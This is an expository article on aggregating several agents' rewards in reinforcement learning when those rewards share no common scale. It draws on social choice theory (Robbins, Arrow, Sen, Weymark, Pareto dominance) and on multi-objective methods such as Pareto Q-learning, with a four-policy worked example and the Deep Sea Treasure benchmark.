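# Choosing how a group of agents should act when their rewards cannot be compared

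## Why agents' rewards may have no common scale

Social choice theory studies how to turn the preferences of several individuals into one decision for all of them. Economists and philosophers developed it with voters and citizens in mind, but computer scientists now face the same problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, a robot, or a person whom a program models) acts to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The problem arises when several agents with different reward functions depend on a single course of action, as when a bus network serves many districts or a robot has two owners. Adding up the rewards, the obvious way to weigh one agent's gain against another's loss, assumes that a unit of one agent's reward is worth as much as a unit of another's. Often there is no information in the problem to determine whether that is true.

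An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that weighs one agent's gain or level of reward against another's, whether the agents are people or machines. Some decision rules make no such comparisons and leave many options open. Others narrow the choice by using a substitute, such as ranks, a fixed starting point or a rough exchange rate.

### Returns and joint policies

The usual model of decisions made over time is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for every step. An agent's return is its expected total reward from a given way of acting. Most authors discount it, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as one received now, for some γ below 1. With several agents, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do, as Rădulescu,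 Mannion and colleagues set out in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019). A joint policy is a rule that fixes what all the agents do in every state. It can also describe one machine that acts for all of them.

In *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), all agents share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but each agent has its own reward function. This gives a multi-objective Markov decision process, in which every step yields a vector of rewards, with one entry per agent, and every joint policy yields a vector of returns.

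The same mathematics also applies to a team with several goals. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) study a team whose members all receive the same reward vector, with one entry for each goal. Weights supplied from outside, which add up to 1, set how much each goal counts. Agents with separate rewards can also each have several goals. Rădulescu and colleagues describe two commuters choosing between taxi and train, who both care about time and money but may weigh them differently.

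Many formulas work whether the entries in a reward vector are one person's objectives or different agents' rewards. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses a welfare function that combines the utilities of "all users (or objectives)". The two cases differ in where the weights could come from. In another example from Rădulescu and colleagues, a patient who weighs the chance of a cure against side effects may be unable to state a formula for the trade-off. But both entries matter to the patient, so the treatment they pick is evidence about the weights. When the entries belong to different agents, no single agent's choices could provide that evidence.

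### Four policies, three winners

Suppose a machine acts for two agents and can follow one of four joint policies, P1 to P4. The table gives each agent's return, followed by their sum for three values of the exchange rate, w. When w is 3, one unit of agent 2's reward counts as three units of agent 1's in the sum.

| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 1.4 | Sum, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
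| P1 | 10 | 1 | **11** | 11.4 | 13 |
| P2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | **11.6** | 18 |
| P3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11.4 | **21** |
| P4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 9.2 | 14 |

With the rewards as given, P1 has the highest sum. Multiplying agent 2's rewards by 1.4 puts P2 first, and multiplying them by 3 puts P3 first. P2 leads only when the multiplier w is between 4/3 and 3/2. P4 never leads, because P2 gives each agent one unit more. The ranking by sum therefore depends on the unit used to measure agent 2's returns but not on their zero point, because adding a constant to all of them changes every sum by the same amount.

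The same thing happens in an example from *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which studies one machine acting for several principals. Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. For a single payment of $1 million each, they can expand it and then earn $6 million each a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice on her own would invest at once and Bob never would. Waiting two years before investing gives the highest sum. But waiting three years is best if Bob's returns count double, and waiting one year is best if they count half. A million dollars may mean more or less to Bob than to Alice, even though measuring both returns in dollars makes the plain sum look natural.

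Bahmani and colleagues remark that a plain sum is a flexible objective, since one can multiply the individual rewards by any desired weights before adding them. By the same reasoning, every plain sum already contains a set of weights, whether or not anyone chose them.

### What behaviour reveals about rewards

The right w cannot be found by observing how the agents behave. Suppose an agent's reward R is replaced at every step by aR + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. This is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. In a task that runs forever with discount factor γ, the return J of each policy becomes aJ + b/(1 − γ), so the policies keep the same ranking and the agent makes the same choices. An observer therefore cannot tell from those choices whether the agent's reward was R or 3R. Alamdari and colleagues distrust the sum because doubling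 an agent's reward leaves that agent's own best policy unchanged but may change which policy has the highest sum.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their trips, notes that adding the constant b to the reward at every step is harmless only if the episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. If a task ends when the agent reaches a goal, an extra point for every step gives the agent a reason to delay reaching it.

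Choices between gambles reveal more about an agent's rewards than choices between certainties, but they still don't put different agents' rewards on a common scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds on a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that an agent's preferences over all gambles between courses of events fix its return function only up to a positive affine transformation. Among the four policies, agent 1 is indifferent between P2 for certain and a gamble that yields P1 with probability p and P3 otherwise when 10p + 3(1 − p) = 6, that is, at p = 3/7. Agent 2 likes P3 best, and is indifferent between P2 for certain and a gamble that yields P3 with probability 3/5 and P1 otherwise. Rescaling either agent's returns doesn't change these probabilities. They show where P2 lies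 between each agent's better and worse alternatives, but not how agent 1's distance from 3 to 10 compares with agent 2's distance from 1 to 6.

This is close to the best case. An observer who sees only that agent 1 always goes for P1 learns that P1 is its favourite, but cannot tell whether P2 is nearly as good or far worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy is consistent with a much wider class of changes to the reward function than rescaling. Even agents whose behaviour reveals more about their second-best options do not fully reveal their rewards. One can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run these extra terms cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which no action can alter. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, under a standard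 model of how experts choose, their behaviour determines the reward function up to exactly these added terms.

In one common model of how agents make mistakes, an agent picks better actions more often, and more reliably when the difference in return is larger. A parameter β sets how sensitive the agent is to that difference. If β is known, tripling the reward changes the agent's behaviour, because it makes fewer mistakes. But β and the size of the reward enter the model only as a product, so an agent with reward 3R and a given β behaves just like one with reward R and three times that β. To infer a common scale from two agents' mistakes, an observer has to assume that both have the same β, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

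Game theory mostly avoids comparing payoffs between players because each player compares only its own. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that one standard textbook starts from each player's preferences and treats the payoff numbers as a representation of them. Any numbers that represent those preferences faithfully are enough when each player chooses for itself. But when someone must choose one joint policy for all the players by adding up their payoffs, the choice of numbers can change which policy has the highest total.

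### Dominance and the Pareto front

We can judge P4 a worse choice than P2 without an exchange rate. The general idea goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One joint policy dominates another if it gives every agent at least as high a return and at least one agent a higher one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of return vectors that the Pareto-optimal policies yield. (Xia and Herrmann define it in the same way, with goals in place of agents.) In the example, the front consists of (10, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 6). The dominance test compares each agent's returns only with that same agent's other returns, so multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive factor does not change the result.

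The four policies form six pairs, and dominance ranks only one of them, placing P2 above P4. The policies in each of the other five pairs are incomparable, meaning that dominance neither ranks one above the other nor makes them equally good. Treating incomparable policies as equally good leads to a contradiction. P1 is incomparable with both P2 and P4, so P2 and P4 would each be as good as P1, and therefore as good as each other. Yet P2 is better for both agents. A procedure that treats incomparable policies as ties can therefore move from P2 to P1 and then to P4, leaving both agents worse off than at the start, without taking a step that it counts as a loss.

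### Levels of comparability

Rewards can be partly comparable, which falls between no comparison at all and a complete common scale. Social choice theorists define each degree of comparability by an invariance condition, which lists the rescalings that must leave the group's choice unchanged. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) lists these conditions for people's welfare, and *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) lists them for engineering systems such as water supply and traffic. The two lists overlap, and together they give five levels of comparability.

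| Comparability level | Rescalings that must not change the choice | A statement that keeps its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | Any increasing function, a separate one for each agent | Agent 1 prefers P1 to P2 |
| Cardinal, no comparison | aR + b, with a separate a and b for each agent | Agent 1 gains four times as much from P2 to P1 as from P4 to P2 |
| Comparable levels | Any increasing function, the same one for all agents | Under P1, agent 1 is better off than agent 2 |
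| Comparable units | aR + b, with one a for all and a separate b for each | From P1 to P2, agent 1 loses more than agent 2 gains |
| Full comparability | aR + b, with the same a and b for all agents | Both of the two preceding statements |

The more rescalings are permitted, the less information a rule can use. At the second level, multiplying agent 2's rewards by 3 must make no difference, so the plain sum can't be used, because its choice changes from P1 to P3. The sum can be used when units are comparable, because multiplying all rewards by a common factor a and adding a separate constant for each agent doesn't change its ranking.

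Comparable levels support a different rule, maximin, which maximizes the return of the worst-off agent. Maximin chooses P2, whose minimum return is 4, compared with 3 for P3 and P4 and 1 for P1. Applying the same increasing function to both agents' returns preserves the order of all the numbers in the example, so the choice stays the same. But if agent 2 has its own zero point, and 6 is added to its returns alone, P1 becomes (10, 7) and P2 becomes (6, 10), and P1 now has the highest minimum. Maximin therefore needs comparable levels, while the sum needs comparable units, and Baccelli notes that neither condition implies the other.

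The level of comparability is partly a design choice as well as a matter of what someone can measure. Shilov and colleagues treat choosing the level as the first step in designing a system, one that politics or public sentiment may guide. More comparability also gives the designer more options. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, see a level that allows more comparison than the first as the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem, the best-known result on how little a group ranking can achieve without comparisons.

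### Robbins's objection

The classic case against interpersonal comparisons comes from the economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He was responding to a popular argument that transferring money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, because people value an extra pound less as their income rises, and so a pound means less to the rich than to the poor. Robbins accepted that any one person values an extra pound less as their income rises, but he rejected the inference that a rich person values it less than a poor person does.

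If two observers disagree about whether A prefers n to m at certain prices, he argued, they can ask A or watch what A does. Neither method can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each insist on having more satisfaction, neither can know the other's mind by introspection, and a blood test would measure only their blood. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people," he concluded, and economics could manage without such comparisons, since the theory of exchange needs only each trader's own order of preference.

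The objection is, if anything, easier to see for artificial agents. An engineer can read a program's reward from memory, which nobody can do with a person, but the size of that reward depends on the unit a programmer chose. Multiplying all of the program's rewards by ten would leave its best policy unchanged.

Critics usually reply that some comparisons are obvious. If a policy prevents one person from breaking a leg but causes another to stub a toe, almost everyone would readily agree that the broken leg matters more. Robbins granted that people make such comparisons every day, but he took their variety across times and places as a sign that they rest on convention. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who believes that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Robbins wrote that we could call this claim hateful but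 could not show that it was false.

The example is less decisive than it looks. A standard of proof too strict to refute the visitor is also too strict to show that other people feel anything at all, and few economists start by doubting that they do. The critics seem to be right about the leg and the toe, but such obvious comparisons only rule out absurd exchange rates. That hardly helps in the four-policy example, where ruling out every w below 1/100 or above 100 still leaves P1, P2 and P3 as possible choices. Singling out P2 requires a w between 4/3 and 3/2. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier work had considered only full comparability and no comparability, and set out to study the cases in between.

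Robbins also argued that even a proven increase in total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to bring it about, because that is a question of ethics. He was not arguing that governments should stop comparing people, and he was content to treat citizens as equally capable of satisfaction as long as nobody called the assumption science. He described the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender" in a reply to him, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

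### No scale, or an unknown one

Rewards with no common scale differ from rewards whose common scale is unknown. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which each entry of the reward vector stands for a good traded on an open market, and prices may move before planning is complete. A correct exchange rate exists or soon will, so it is sensible to compute in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible rate, then choose among them once the prices are known. In the four-policy example, the machine would keep P1, P2 and P3 and discard P4.

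When the scale is unknown, it also makes sense to gather evidence about w or assign probabilities to its possible values. But these probabilities determine the choice only if one also knows whose unit stays constant across those values. Suppose w is either 1/2 or 3, with equal chances. In agent 1's units, a unit of agent 2's reward is worth 1.75 on average, and P3 has the highest expected sum, 13.5, against 13 for P2 and 11.75 for P1. In agent 2's units, a unit of agent 1's reward is worth either 2 or 1/3, or 7/6 on average, so P1 has the highest expected sum, about 12.7, and P3 has the lowest.

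Without a common scale, there is nothing to estimate. Someone can still set w to 1.4, but that is a decision about how much each agent counts, and no later observation could show it to be wrong. Real cases often mix the two situations. Shilov and colleagues list several obstacles to comparing costs. A farm's yield for a given amount of water may just be hard to predict, in which case better models would help. The value of an hour's travel time depends on a traveller's circumstances in ways the decision maker may be unable to compare. Customers may have an incentive to exaggerate how much electricity they need. A designer may also set a comparison aside on purpose, for example by deciding whether a traffic system should give priority to vehicles that have already lost time.

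Better data would remove the first of these obstacles but not the last. None of them implies that a group needs comparisons to choose well. Baccelli treats that as a separate question, since two people can agree that satisfactory group decisions require interpersonal comparisons and still disagree about whether anyone can make them.

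## What a ranking without comparisons can look like

The main evidence that groups need to compare agents' rewards is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that take each agent's ranking of the options, which here are joint policies, and produce one ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no such rule can work for every possible set of rankings and also meet a few conditions that each seem reasonable on their own.

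### Arrow's conditions

Arrow's rules use only the order in which each agent places the policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what has become their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the agents could have.
- Ordering: the group's ranking is complete, so that for any two policies it places one above the other or ties them. It is also transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
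- Weak Pareto: if every agent strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: no single agent gets its way on every pair of policies about which it has a strict preference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the agents rank x and y, and not on where they place a third policy.

With two or more agents and three or more policies, no rule satisfies all five. Majority voting on each pair of policies satisfies all but ordering. Suppose agent 1 ranks three policies x, y, z from best to worst, agent 2 ranks them y, z, x, and agent 3 ranks them z, x, y. Then two agents prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The group's preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy it adopts, a majority prefers another.

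Arrow insisted on an unrestricted domain because he wanted a rule that could be in place before anyone knew the members' preferences. An engineer who programs a shared machine before knowing who will own it also needs such a rule.

### Why cardinal returns do not help

Agents in reinforcement learning have returns as well as rankings, and returns carry information about the strength of a preference. Sen proved in 1970 that this information does not help as long as each agent's scale can change separately, which is the second comparability level, cardinal with no comparison. Blackorby and Bossert explain that a rule comparing two policies uses two returns from each agent. Choosing a and b in aR + b can turn any two different returns into any other two in the same order. If such a change must not affect the group's decision, only the order of the two returns can matter.

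In the four-policy example, agent 1 prefers P1 to P2 and P2 to P3, while agent 2 has the opposite preferences. Suppose agent 1's returns R are replaced by ¾R − 3/2 and agent 2's by ⅔R + 10/3. The returns of P1 change from (10, 1) to (6, 4), and those of P2 from (6, 4) to (3, 6). These are the original returns of P2 and P3. If a rule depends only on returns and is unaffected by changes of scale, it must therefore treat the two pairs alike, so if it places P1 above P2, it must place P2 above P3. Similar rescalings connect all five pairs on which the agents disagree.

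That leaves three possibilities. If agent 1 wins one of these conflicts, it wins them all, and the group's ranking is agent 1's (P1, P2, P4, P3). If agent 2 wins one, the group's ranking is agent 2's (P3, P2, P4, P1). If the rule declares one conflict a tie, it must declare all five ties, so P2 would have to tie with P4 even though both agents prefer P2. This is the same contradiction that comes from treating incomparable policies as equally good, so the group has no ranking unless one agent is a dictator.

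This argument assumes that the rule ranks policies using only the agents' returns, but Arrow's framework allows little else. Blackorby and Bossert explain that a rule with an unrestricted domain must use only returns if it satisfies independence and treats two policies as equally good whenever every agent gets the same return from both.

Sen's impossibility result depends on both the lack of a common scale and independence, which bars a rule from using third options to rank a pair. Some cardinal information survives separate rescaling, such as the probability of 3/7 at which agent 1 is indifferent between P2 and a gamble on P1 and P3. But Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that comparing one agent's gains always takes at least three options. The 3/7 involves three policies, so independence prevents a rule from using it to rank P1 against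 P2.

### Leaving pairs unranked

Many people would give up completeness, the requirement that a group's ranking compare every pair of policies, before any other condition. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought it perhaps the most questionable axiom even for a single person's preferences. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark (1984) worked out what follows from dropping completeness while keeping transitivity, unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence.

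He proved that every such rule has exactly one oligarchy, a set of agents with two powers. If all its members strictly prefer x to y, so does the whole group. If two members have opposite strict preferences about x and y, the group leaves that pair unranked.

The proof begins with the smallest set of agents that gets its way whenever it is unanimous. Such a set exists because weak Pareto gives this power to all the agents together. Suppose that some members of the set prefer x to y and the rest do not, yet the group ranks y at least as high as x. By independence, the agents can place a third policy z anywhere without changing the group's ranking of x and y. Let the members who prefer x to y place z between the two, let the other members place z below both, and let everyone outside the set prefer z to y. All members then prefer x to z, so the group does too, and by transitivity it also prefers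 y to z. But the only agents who prefer y to z are the members who did not prefer x to y, so they have prevailed against everyone else. An earlier step of the proof shows that agents who can do this for one pair of policies can do it for every pair. These members would therefore form a smaller set that always gets its way, which contradicts the assumption that the original set was the smallest.

A dictator is an oligarchy with one member, so two agents can form only three oligarchies: agent 1, agent 2, or both. In the four-policy example, either agent alone would rank all six pairs, while the two together rank only one pair, P2 above P4. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and having a nearly complete ranking.

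If the rule must also treat the agents alike, so that swapping their preferences makes no difference, the oligarchy has to include everyone. Weymark then strengthens weak Pareto slightly, so that the group prefers x to y when at least one agent does and none prefers y to x. This leaves only the strong Pareto rule, which places x at least as high as y exactly when every agent does. It is the same as the dominance test. Without a way to compare agents, no stronger rule can give a transitive ranking, treat agents equally and satisfy independence. The result also holds for cardinal returns on separate scales, for the same reason that Sen's does.

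The strong Pareto rule ranks very little when there are many agents. If ten agents had random and unrelated rankings, they would all agree about a given pair in only one case out of 512. The philosopher Allan Gibbard thought any oligarchy was a poor way to govern, because a small one is undemocratic and a large one "is paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, object that a single dissenter has the same effect as an even split. They suggest letting a group preference hold to a degree, equal in the simplest case to the share of agents who have it. If two of three agents prefer x to y, the group prefers x to y to degree 2/3. A lone dissenter can then lower the degree but cannot bring it to zero. This describes the disagreement better, but a machine still has to choose an action. If it acts on every preference with a degree above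 one half, it follows majority rule, and the circle of x, y and z returns with a degree of 2/3 at each step.

### Calling every conflict a tie

One can instead keep completeness and relax transitivity. Sen proposed requiring only strict preference to be transitive, not ties. Gibbard (2014), *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969–70, works out the consequences. There is again an oligarchy, but when its members disagree about two options, the group is indifferent between them. Equal treatment and the stronger Pareto condition again leave a single rule, Sen's Pareto extension rule, which counts x as at least as good as y unless y dominates x.

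Among the four policies, the rule ranks P2 above P4 and ties the other five pairs. Treating those pairs as tied makes no difference to a single choice from the whole list. Weymark observes that when no agent is indifferent between any two options, the strong Pareto rule and the Pareto extension rule leave the same options unbeaten, which here are P1, P2 and P3.

The difference appears when a machine changes its policy one step at a time, because a tie permits a swap in either direction. The rule allows the machine to swap P2 for P3 and then P3 for P4, so it can end up with a policy that is worse for both agents, just as it could by going through P1.

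This can happen by chance. If the machine receives a random proposal at each step and accepts any that the rule does not count as worse, it spends a sixth of its time at P4 in the long run. An outsider who controls the proposals can do more damage. Both agents prefer P2 to P4, so both would pay something to return to P2. The outsider can collect that payment, lead the machine to P4 again, and repeat.

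The drift happens only if the machine forgets policies it has given up. The economist Charles Plott studied choosers who divide the options into batches, pick from each batch, then pick again from the survivors. The outcome is the same for every division if strict preference is transitive and the chooser keeps all the tied options. With the batches {P2, P3} and {P1, P4}, all four policies survive the first round and P4 drops out in the second. A machine that keeps only P3 from the first batch has nothing left that beats P4. It could avoid the loss by remembering every policy it has given up and refusing any policy that one of them dominates, but then its choices would depend on its history.

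### Giving each agent a veto

The strong Pareto rule does not rank P2 and P3 as equally good, so it does not permit swapping them, but it does not forbid the swap either. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) treats a missing preference as a decision to keep what one has. Its example is a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has. An indifferent committee would switch back and forth whenever someone asked.

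Giving each agent a veto stops the drift. Every change that the committee approves leaves each member at least as well off, so no series of changes can make anyone worse off. The machine would move from P4 only to P2, and it would never move from P1, P2 or P3.

Wentworth argues that such a committee can reproduce any set of preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The order dimension is the smallest number of members needed so that the group prefers one option to another exactly when every member scores the first higher. The four-policy example needs two members.

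The disadvantage is that the outcome depends almost entirely on the starting policy. If the machine begins with P1, agent 1 keeps a return of 10 and can block any attempt to raise agent 2's return above 1. If it begins with P3, agent 2 has the advantage. Whoever chooses the default policy therefore has more influence than either agent has through its veto. The rule also gives no guidance to a committee that has no policy yet and must choose among P1, P2 and P3.

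Wentworth and a co-author later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that vetoes can also block changes that together would benefit everyone. In their example, John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but anchovy is John's least favourite of the three and David's favourite. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the changes on offer, they can be stuck with mushroom. They would do better to sign a contract in advance in which each gives up one veto.

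P4, P3 and P2 have the same pattern as mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. Suppose the machine starts at P4 with probability 1/4 and at P3 with probability 3/4, and then gets one proposal, which is to move to P3 if it is at P4 and to P2 if it is at P3. Without a contract, agent 1 vetoes the move to P3 and agent 2 vetoes the move to P2, so the expected returns are 3.5 for agent 1 and 5.25 for agent 2. Now suppose they sign a contract under which agent 1 always allows the move from P4 to P3, and agent 2 allows the move from P3 to P2 with probability 1/3. The machine still ends at P3 with probability 3/4, but otherwise it ends at P2 instead of P4. The expected returns rise to 3.75 and 5.5. The randomization matters because if agent 2 always allowed its move, its expected return would be 4.5, which is less than it gets without a contract.

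Both agents gain from this contract, and nobody has to compare their gains. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that a group will have reason to keep making such contracts until it ranks all its options and acts like a single agent with one utility function. They call their argument a sketch and list its weak points. The argument works only if the members agree about how likely each proposal is, and if they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote. The contract also adds nothing if a direct move from P4 to P2 is always available, because the committee would accept that move without a contract.

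The argument has a larger gap when the group's members have no common scale. It gives the agents a reason to adopt some complete ranking, but many complete rankings place P2 above P4, some with P1 at the top and others with P3. The post leaves the choice among them to bargaining, which again raises the question of how much each agent's gain should count.

### What each escape gives up

The contract is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it violates independence. Agent 1 lets the machine move from P4 to P3 only because P2 may come next. If P2 were not an option, or if agent 1 liked it less, agent 1 would keep its veto. How the group treats P3 and P4 therefore depends on a third policy. The table lists this and other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

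| Condition to drop | A rule that becomes possible | Result for the four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dictatorship | Follow one agent | P1 or P3 |
| Completeness | Strong Pareto rule | P1, P2 and P3 all remain |
| Transitivity of ties | Pareto extension rule | The same three remain, but swaps can lead to P4 |
| Unrestricted domain | Majority vote on options that lie along a line | No help, since two agents tie on five of the six pairs |
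| Independence | Contracts about future vetoes | The treatment of P3 and P4 depends on P2 |
| The ban on comparisons | Maximin | P2 |

One rule ranks the agents by priority, so that agent 2 decides only where agent 1 is indifferent. This rule belongs in the first row because it makes agent 1 a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Restricting the domain works well when it is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a family of three bears who must agree on the temperature of one pot of porridge. Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is from that favourite. When an odd number of agents have such preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle agent's favourite wins. Agents might have such preferences over joint policies that differ only in one number, such as a speed limit, but they usually will not when policies differ in many ways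 at once.

Grades can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but a shared language of grades is already an interpersonal comparison. Suppose each agent calls each policy good, acceptable or poor, and the group ranks the policies by their median grade. With an odd number of agents, this satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. But it works only if different agents mean much the same thing by "good". The philosopher Michael Morreau has shown that when agents' thresholds for the grades can differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

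Critics attack independence more than any other condition. Arrow defended it in 1963 on the ground that nobody can observe people's preferences about options that are not available. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames this reasoning on an unreflective use of logical positivism, the view that only observable claims have meaning, and thinks it has done great harm to welfare economics. Arrow's defence may justify ignoring unavailable options, but it does not cover available ones, and independence forbids a rule to use preferences about those too when it ranks two other options. In the American presidential election of 2000, for instance, independence would require the group's ranking of Gore and Bush to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was on the same ballot. Similarly, a machine that has computed the returns of all four policies already has both agents' returns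 from P2 when it compares P3 with P4.

Independence can also rule out information relevant to fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how each would feel about having the other's basket, which is a third option besides the present division and any proposed change to it. The economist Marc Fleurbaey uses this example to argue for a weaker form of independence, which would let a rule consider which other options each person finds exactly as good as the two being compared.

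In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard accepts, for the sake of discussion, Arrow's argument that unavailable options should not influence a group's choice, and uses it to question another of Arrow's assumptions. Arrow also assumed that a group has one fixed ranking, whatever options are available, and always chooses the available option that ranks highest. But if unavailable options should not matter, it is hard to see why the group needs a single ranking that covers every option. It could make a new ranking for each list of available options, using the agents' preferences about everything on that list. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every agent's ranking, can work this way.

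The best argument for independence is that rules without it are easier to manipulate. Under the Borda count, a voter can help a favourite by dishonestly ranking its closest rival last. An agent whose reward function is open to inspection has less room to lie, but whoever chooses the list of policies can still manipulate the result, because adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which of the others wins. Dominance avoids this problem, since adding a third policy never changes whether P2 dominates P4.

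## Learning the whole Pareto front, and how large it grows

Dominance removes P4 from the four-policy example and leaves P1, P2 and P3. We can see this from a table of returns, but most decision problems have too many policies to list, and nobody knows their returns in advance. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have built algorithms that learn the whole Pareto front by trial and error, usually so that a person can choose a policy from it afterwards. They mostly treat the entries in a return vector as one user's goals, but the algorithms work the same way when each entry is a different agent's return.

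### Deep Sea Treasure

The usual test problem is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine starts in the top left corner of a small grid and moves one cell at a time. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the run ends when the submarine reaches one. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists their original values as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. Each step gives a time reward of −1. The shortest routes take 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 17 and 19 steps, so the return vectors run from (1, −1) to (124, −19), with treasure first and time second. A richer treasure always takes longer to reach, and a detour only adds steps, so these ten vectors are the whole front. The first entry could be a shipowner's reward, and the second the reward of a crew who want to go home.

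A weighted sum can reach only two of the ten. Suppose each step subtracts c units of treasure from the score. The nearest treasure scores 1 − c and the richest scores 124 − 19c, so the richest scores highest when c is below about 6.8 and the nearest does when c is above that. At the switching point both score about −6, while the treasure worth 50 scores about −46. On a graph of the front, a weighted sum selects the first point that a straight line touches as it moves in from outside, so it never selects a point in a hollow between two others.

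Rădulescu and colleagues define a convex coverage set as a set that contains a best policy for every possible weighting. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this set has two members for the original Deep Sea Treasure. Its experiments use a redrawn map on which each treasure is best for about a tenth of all weightings.

In the four-policy example, a weighted sum ranks P2 first only when the exchange rate w is in the narrow range between 4/3 and 3/2. If P2 gave agent 2 a return of 3.8 instead of 4, it would still lie on the Pareto front, but no w would rank it first.

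A lottery that follows P1 with probability 3/7 and P3 otherwise would then beat it, with expected returns of 6 and about 3.86. Similarly, a submarine that chooses the nearest or the richest treasure with equal probability averages 62.5 units of treasure in 10 steps, which dominates 50 units in 14. Rădulescu and colleagues note that the convex coverage set is enough to build the whole front when policies may be randomized.

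The reason to learn the other eight treasures is therefore to avoid randomness. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, give the example of a hydroelectric plant whose managers do not want a policy that might drain the reservoir completely, even if it is optimal. Agents with separate rewards may also object to lotteries, because a lottery between P1 and P3 always leaves one agent with its worst return on the front.

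### Pareto Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. When rewards are vectors, there is usually no best action, so the maximum is undefined.

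Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, replace the number with a set of vectors and the maximum with a step that deletes dominated vectors. Their algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, adapts an equation that White published in 1982 for problems whose rules are already known. If action a always leads from s to the same next state s′, the equation is

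Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · ND(all vectors in Q(s′, a′), for every action a′)

where R(s, a) is the reward vector for the step and ND removes every vector that another one dominates.

With γ = 1, diving from the cell to the right of the submarine's starting point reaches the treasure worth 2 in two steps, which gives the vector (2, −2). Going left and then down reaches the treasure worth 1, also in two steps, but the algorithm deletes the resulting vector, (1, −2), because (2, −2) dominates it. Paths from this cell to more valuable treasures give eight more nondominated vectors. The algorithm carries all nine remaining vectors back to the starting cell by adding (0, −1) for the step between the cells, so (2, −2) becomes (2, −3). Diving from the starting cell gives (1, −1), which completes the front of ten vectors.

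Learning these sets from experience is harder than learning single numbers. A learner can average an old and a new estimate of a number, but two sets may differ in size, and there is no obvious way to pair their members. Van Moffaert and Nowé therefore store the average immediate reward separately from the set of vectors of future rewards.

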